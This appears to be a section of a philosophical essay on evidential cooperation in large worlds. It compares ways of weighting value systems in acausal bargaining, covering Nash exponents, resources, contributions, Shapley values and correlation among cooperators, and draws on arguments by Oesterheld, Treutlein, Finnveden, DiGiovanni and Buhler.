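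But this explanation can't show that the measure is neutral. Agents who ignore weight may be doing well in low-weight branches, and we can dismiss them as rare only if we already measure rarity by weight. A shared habit of caring about branches in proportion to their weight would help agents settle on the same compromise, but it would not give those in low-weight branches, who might never have agreed to it, a reason to accept a smaller exponent as fair.

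## Other grounds for weight: resources, contribution and correlation

Head counts and measures describe how much of reality a type occupies, but not what its members can do there. A civilisation that produces a lot, or is especially likely to return a favour, might have a better claim to bargaining weight than one that is merely common.

### Equal gains for everyone

Oesterheld first asks why agents should weigh different goals impartially at all. Suppose two agents in symmetrical positions can each either take some utility for themselves or give the other slightly more. If both give, both are slightly better off than if both take. But if each weighs its own goals even a little more than the other's, both will sometimes take when they would have been better off both giving. Oesterheld thinks, without a formal proof, that all compromises biased in this way are wasteful. Treutlein's theorem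 that everyone must maximise the same weighted sum has since supplied most of the missing proof.

This argument only rules out agents who each favour their own goals. If everyone agrees to favour art, nobody turns down a worthwhile exchange. Among the sums that everyone could share, Oesterheld proposes choosing the one that gives all parties the same expected gain from the compromise. In the original art and knowledge example, this condition selects (0.91, 0.41), where both types gain 0.16. That is closer to the result with prior exponents, (0.92, 0.39), than to the result with equal exponents, (0.88, 0.48). The condition depends on a common unit of utility, but Oesterheld points out that a badly chosen unit does less harm here than in a plain sum, because everyone still gains something.

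Sometimes no weighted sum can meet the condition. Oesterheld's cake-sharing game has two flavours and three players. Maximising a weighted sum gives all the cake of each flavour to the player who adds most to the sum by eating it, so at least one player gets nothing unless there is a tie. The Nash solution avoids this problem because it picks a division directly.

It is also unclear what to measure the gains against. We could compare the full compromise with no compromise, or with one that all but one agent join. In the second comparison, an agent whose values many others share gains almost nothing by joining. This incentive problem motivates Oesterheld's suggestion that gains should follow resources.

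Another way to set the coefficients is *variance normalisation*, which rescales the parties' utility functions to equal variance. Oesterheld considers it promising because, under certain assumptions, it is the only method that gives all parties the same voting power. In Treutlein's two-player game, however, it leaves player 1 worse off. Player 1 must give up one unit so that player 2 gains three, and player 2 has nothing to offer in return because it already does what is best for player 1.

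No trade was possible in that game, but the method also fails in the art and knowledge example, where both types can gain. If we treat all ways of dividing resources as equally likely, the amounts of art and knowledge vary equally, so both goals get the same coefficient. This gives the unweighted sum, under which type 1 does worse than it would alone. Equal voting power is a poor standard when one party supplies three quarters of the resources.

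### Nine universes against one

In that example, type 1 has three times as many universes as type 2 and therefore three times the resources. To separate the number of universes from resources, suppose that type 1 has nine universes and type 2 has one, but that type 2's universe is nine times as productive as each of type 1's. We can choose the scale so that each type produces 0.5 units of its own good if it ignores the other. The disagreement point is then (0.5, 0.5), and the feasible set is again a quarter disc of radius 1.

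| Rule | Type 1's utility | Type 2's utility | Share of resources spent on art |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compromise | 0.50 | 0.50 | all by type 1, none by type 2 |
| Equal exponents | 0.71 | 0.71 | 50% by everyone |
| Exponents 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 69% by everyone |
| Sum with coefficients 9 to 1 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 99% by everyone |

When the exponents are proportional to the number of universes each type occupies, type 1 gains six times as much as type 2. Type 2's civilisation gives up 0.22 units of knowledge at home to produce 0.42 units of art, and gets 0.28 units of knowledge from the other nine universes, which together give up only 0.08 units of art. If the 9 to 1 ratio applies to utility coefficients instead, type 2 would be far better off refusing the deal.

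The two types bring the same amount to the bargain and could do equally well without it. They differ only in how many separate regions their resources occupy, which seems a weak reason for type 2 to accept a sixth of type 1's gain. Someone might defend the unequal exponents by saying that productivity is a matter of luck and shouldn't affect anyone's claims. That is a good reason not to let a rich region take more food or medicine than a poor one, but in this example the nine civilisations do not have to divide the art among themselves, and no one has unmet needs.

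This case counts against weighting by universes, but it does not show that exponents should follow resources. The types have equal resources here, so weighting by resources gives the same result as giving each value system one share. To distinguish these two rules, suppose each type has one universe and type 1's is three times as productive. The feasible set and the disagreement point are then the same as in the original example, and exponents proportional to resources have the same effect as prior exponents had there. Resources already raise type 1's disagreement point, so using them as exponents too is open to the same double-counting objection as using numbers of universes.

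### What the parties can do for each other

Resources are also a poor guide to what a party contributes, because some parties can do a lot for themselves but very little for others. Treutlein gives an example with three players. Players 1 and 2 can each produce 3 units for themselves, 2.5 units each for players 1 and 2, or 2 units each for all three players. Player 3 can produce 3 units for itself or half a unit each for players 1 and 2. Without a compromise, each player gets 3 units.

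The Nash solution with equal exponents gives the players (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). Player 3 gains the most, although it still works only for itself. Players 1 and 2 could instead ignore player 3, work for each other and get 5 each. The Nash solution therefore lies outside the *core*, the set of coalitionally stable outcomes. The outcome (5, 5, 3) is in the core. Treutlein finds the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution no fairer in this game, since it also gives player 3 the largest gain.

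Changing the exponents doesn't solve the problem. If player 3 has an exponent of *w*, up to one half, and the other two share the rest equally, the weighted Nash solution is

$$(5-2w,\;\; 5-2w,\;\; 3+8w).$$

Players 1 and 2 get less than 5 whenever *w* is above zero, so stability requires player 3 to have no weight. Weighting by universes can make this shortfall much larger. If player 3's resources were spread over eight universes and the other players had one universe each, player 3's exponent would be 0.8 and the others' would be 0.1 each. The solution would be (4, 4, 7), which gives player 3 the most it could get under any arrangement.

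Treutlein suggests a different disagreement point, at which nobody makes threats and each player does its best assuming the others form whatever groups are worst for it. When utilities add up across universes, there is always a stable outcome that leaves nobody below this point, but the Nash solution may not select such an outcome. In this game, the new disagreement point is still (3, 3, 3), because a player acting alone does nothing for the others, so the Nash solution is as unstable as before.

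Finnveden gives a harsher example in *Asymmetric ECL*. Two players can gain $2 each from a deal that costs a third player $2. If all three cooperate, they have only $3 to share, so giving the first two $2 each would leave the third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Finnveden expects the pair to cooperate and exclude the third player, unless they have some wider reason to treat people fairly.

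Oesterheld offers such a reason with a thought experiment in which people stand in a line, and each can add either $5 to the next person's payoff or $2 to their own. People who don't know their place in the line should give, even though the person they help can't help them back, because their giving is evidence that the person before them gives too. Excluding weak agents from a compromise is likewise evidence that stronger agents will exclude you. But this reply depends on people not knowing their position. Someone who knows they are first in line has nobody before them, and players 1 and 2 in Treutlein's game know that they are the useful ones. Before learning their positions, all three players might prefer the Nash solution, which pays 4.78 on average compared with 4.33 for the stable outcome, but that argument again relies on the ex ante standpoint.

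### Credit for contributions

The Shapley value, used earlier to divide a surplus between constituencies of different sizes, rewards contributions less drastically. Oesterheld mentions it as a possible model for measuring a party's power. Suppose the players in Treutlein's game could pass utility to one another like money. Each could secure 3 alone, players 1 and 2 could secure 10 together, either of them could secure 7 with player 3, and all three could secure 15. Player 3 adds 3 if it joins first, 4 if it joins second and 5 if it joins last. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 4. The other two players get 5.5 each, and no group could do better on its own.

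Universes that never interact can't carry out this division. To reach a total of 15, players 1 and 2 have to work for all three, which gives payoffs of (4, 4, 7). Player 3 would then have to transfer 3 units to the others and has no good way to do so. The Shapley value also requires a common unit of utility.

As a thought experiment, it still helps show when a type should get credit for its numbers. Suppose that the ten universes in the nine-to-one case join one at a time, that utility is again transferable, and that a group's value is all the art and knowledge it can produce, counting a good only if some member wants it. Type 2's single universe then gets about 0.79, and the nine others get about 0.62 between them. A trade needs the knowledge lovers' universe, but it can start with any one of the nine art lovers' universes. In the example of the two constituencies, the larger one got nearly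 everything only because their surplus required every member. Counting members is a reasonable way to measure contribution only when all members are equally hard to replace.

### Trade between unequal groups

Finnveden also examines when two groups of different sizes and abilities can make a deal. In a two-person case, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each thinks that keeping the deal makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to keep it. If Bob sends $2.33, both expect to gain about 17 cents, and Finnveden considers this equal split the most natural. It meets Oesterheld's equal-gains condition, with money as the common unit.

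With large groups, each agent also has to consider others who share its values. Suppose that each of the $n_A$ members of group A can give up $l_A$ units of its own goal to produce $g_B$ units for group B's goal. Group B has $n_B$ members, who can each give up $l_B$ to produce $g_A$. Let $c_{AB}$ be how much more likely a member of A thinks a member of B is to keep to the deal if it does so itself, and let $c_{AA}$ be the same for other members of A. When both groups are very large, the deal is worthwhile for both if

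$$n_B\,c_{AB}\,g_A > n_A\,c_{AA}\,l_A \qquad\text{and}\qquad n_A\,c_{BA}\,g_B > n_B\,c_{BB}\,l_B.$$

If either group can adjust how much help it gives, there is a deal that satisfies both conditions exactly when

$$\frac{c_{AB}\,c_{BA}}{c_{AA}\,c_{BB}}\cdot\frac{g_A\,g_B}{l_A\,l_B} > 1.$$

The group sizes cancel. A more numerous group gives up more in total, but the other group can compensate by giving more per member.

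In Finnveden's example, group A wants paperclips and group B wants staples. A's members can make six staples for each paperclip they give up, while B's members can only exchange one for one. Each member thinks their choice shifts their own group's choices by 20 percentage points and the other group's by 10. The left-hand side is then ¼ × 6 = 1.5, so a deal is possible.

The same conditions also limit the terms. For every six staples that group A makes, group B has to make between two and three paperclips. If A has nine times as many members as B, each member of B has to make 18 to 27 paperclips for every six staples from each member of A, but the range for the groups as a whole is unchanged. Relative numbers therefore affect how much each agent must do, but not which exchanges between the two value systems are acceptable. They could still help to choose a point within the range, but that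 would need an independent argument.

### Counting only those who can return the favour

The correlations in Finnveden's formula suggest another way to count, since ECL gives agents no reason to help those whose choices are uncorrelated with their own. Oesterheld calculates that in a single exchange, if the other agent is 80 per cent likely to do whatever you do, helping is worthwhile only when they gain more than 5/3 of what you lose. With perfect correlation, they need only gain more than you lose.

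Treutlein models this by dividing each type into cooperators, whose choices are evidence about one another's, and others, whose choices are independent of the cooperators'. A cooperator can leave the others out of its calculation, because its decision is no evidence of what they will do. The resulting model has the same form as the original, except that the probabilities describe only cooperators.

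This change can reverse the weights. Suppose 750 of 1,000 universes contain art lovers and 250 contain knowledge lovers, but only a tenth of the art lovers are cooperators, compared with nine tenths of the knowledge lovers. That leaves 75 cooperators who want art and 225 who want knowledge. With exponents proportional to their numbers, the cooperators spend 15 per cent of their resources on art, whereas they would spend 85 per cent under a compromise that included everybody.

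Whether weighting by cooperators is fair depends on what the weights are for. If they are meant to reward reciprocity, the 675 other art lovers have earned no weight. If every occupied universe has an equal claim, as the argument for prior weights assumes, those 675 should still count, because more art is good by their values whether or not they would have helped to produce it. Weighting by cooperators therefore means giving up the equal-claims premise or restricting it to participants.

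### Do agents mostly correlate with their own kind?

In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) proposes a model of decision-making in which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If so, evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) may give people little reason to act differently.

Jim Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) defends a similar conclusion, though Buhler now thinks DiGiovanni makes the case better. Buhler argues that two agents' choices are evidence about each other only if the agents endorse the same decision theory, process information in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. Even the same person might reason differently after a change of mood. When two agents meet these conditions, the most likely explanation is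 a common origin, just as two animals that look and behave alike usually share an ancestor. A common origin would also tend to give them similar values. Buhler concludes that the agents correlated with you probably either share your values or have values that you can't predict.

Suppose that, in Treutlein's model, art lovers and knowledge lovers are equally common, but each type's choices are nine times as strongly connected with those of its own type as with those of the other. This has the same effect as a 90 per cent posterior belief in one's own type. The gains from trade are then small, since the best symmetrical compromise is only 0.6 per cent better than no compromise.

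One reply is that the universe may contain an enormous number of correlated agents with different values, even if they are a tiny minority. Buhler accepts that the gains might then be large. They could be large in absolute terms, but they would stay small as a proportion of what each type already gets. This is because, in Finnveden's formula, correlated agents who share your values also give something up when you cooperate, and adding more agents of both kinds doesn't change the balance between them.

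A more direct reply is Oesterheld's view that decision theory and values are largely independent. A decision theory is a method for achieving goals, whatever they are, so people with very different goals can adopt the same one. For example, Oesterheld notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik, who both write about decision theory, agree that non-causal considerations matter but have quite different values. This argument doesn't address Buhler's point that a shared theory may not be enough for correlation.

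Finnveden's approach better addresses that point. Agents in different situations may have no obviously matching actions, but they can make the same abstract choice, such as following a policy that every participant expects to benefit from. That choice doesn't refer to art or knowledge, so it could connect agents with different goals more closely than a particular act would. The choice matters here if it strengthens the connection between types relative to the connection within them. Finnveden still expects agents to have more influence on those who resemble them, and doubts whether the method works when everyone is guessing what everyone else believes.

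Agents could also investigate whom they correlate with. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden considers an agent that follows evidential decision theory and then redesigns itself. Its successor would gather evidence about which agents the original was correlated with at the time of the change, and would try to benefit them. Such evidence could make a count of correlated agents more accurate without changing which agents should be counted.

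Even with an accurate count, the types would disagree about the exponents if each relied on its own correlations. In the nine-to-one correlation case, art lovers would assign 90 per cent of the weight to art, and knowledge lovers 90 per cent to knowledge. Treutlein's version avoids this conflict because the two types have equally many cooperators, so both exponents are one half, and the stronger correlation within types affects only the posterior beliefs. The choice of exponents then matters very little, because neither type could gain more than about 1.2 per cent without leaving the other worse off than with no compromise.
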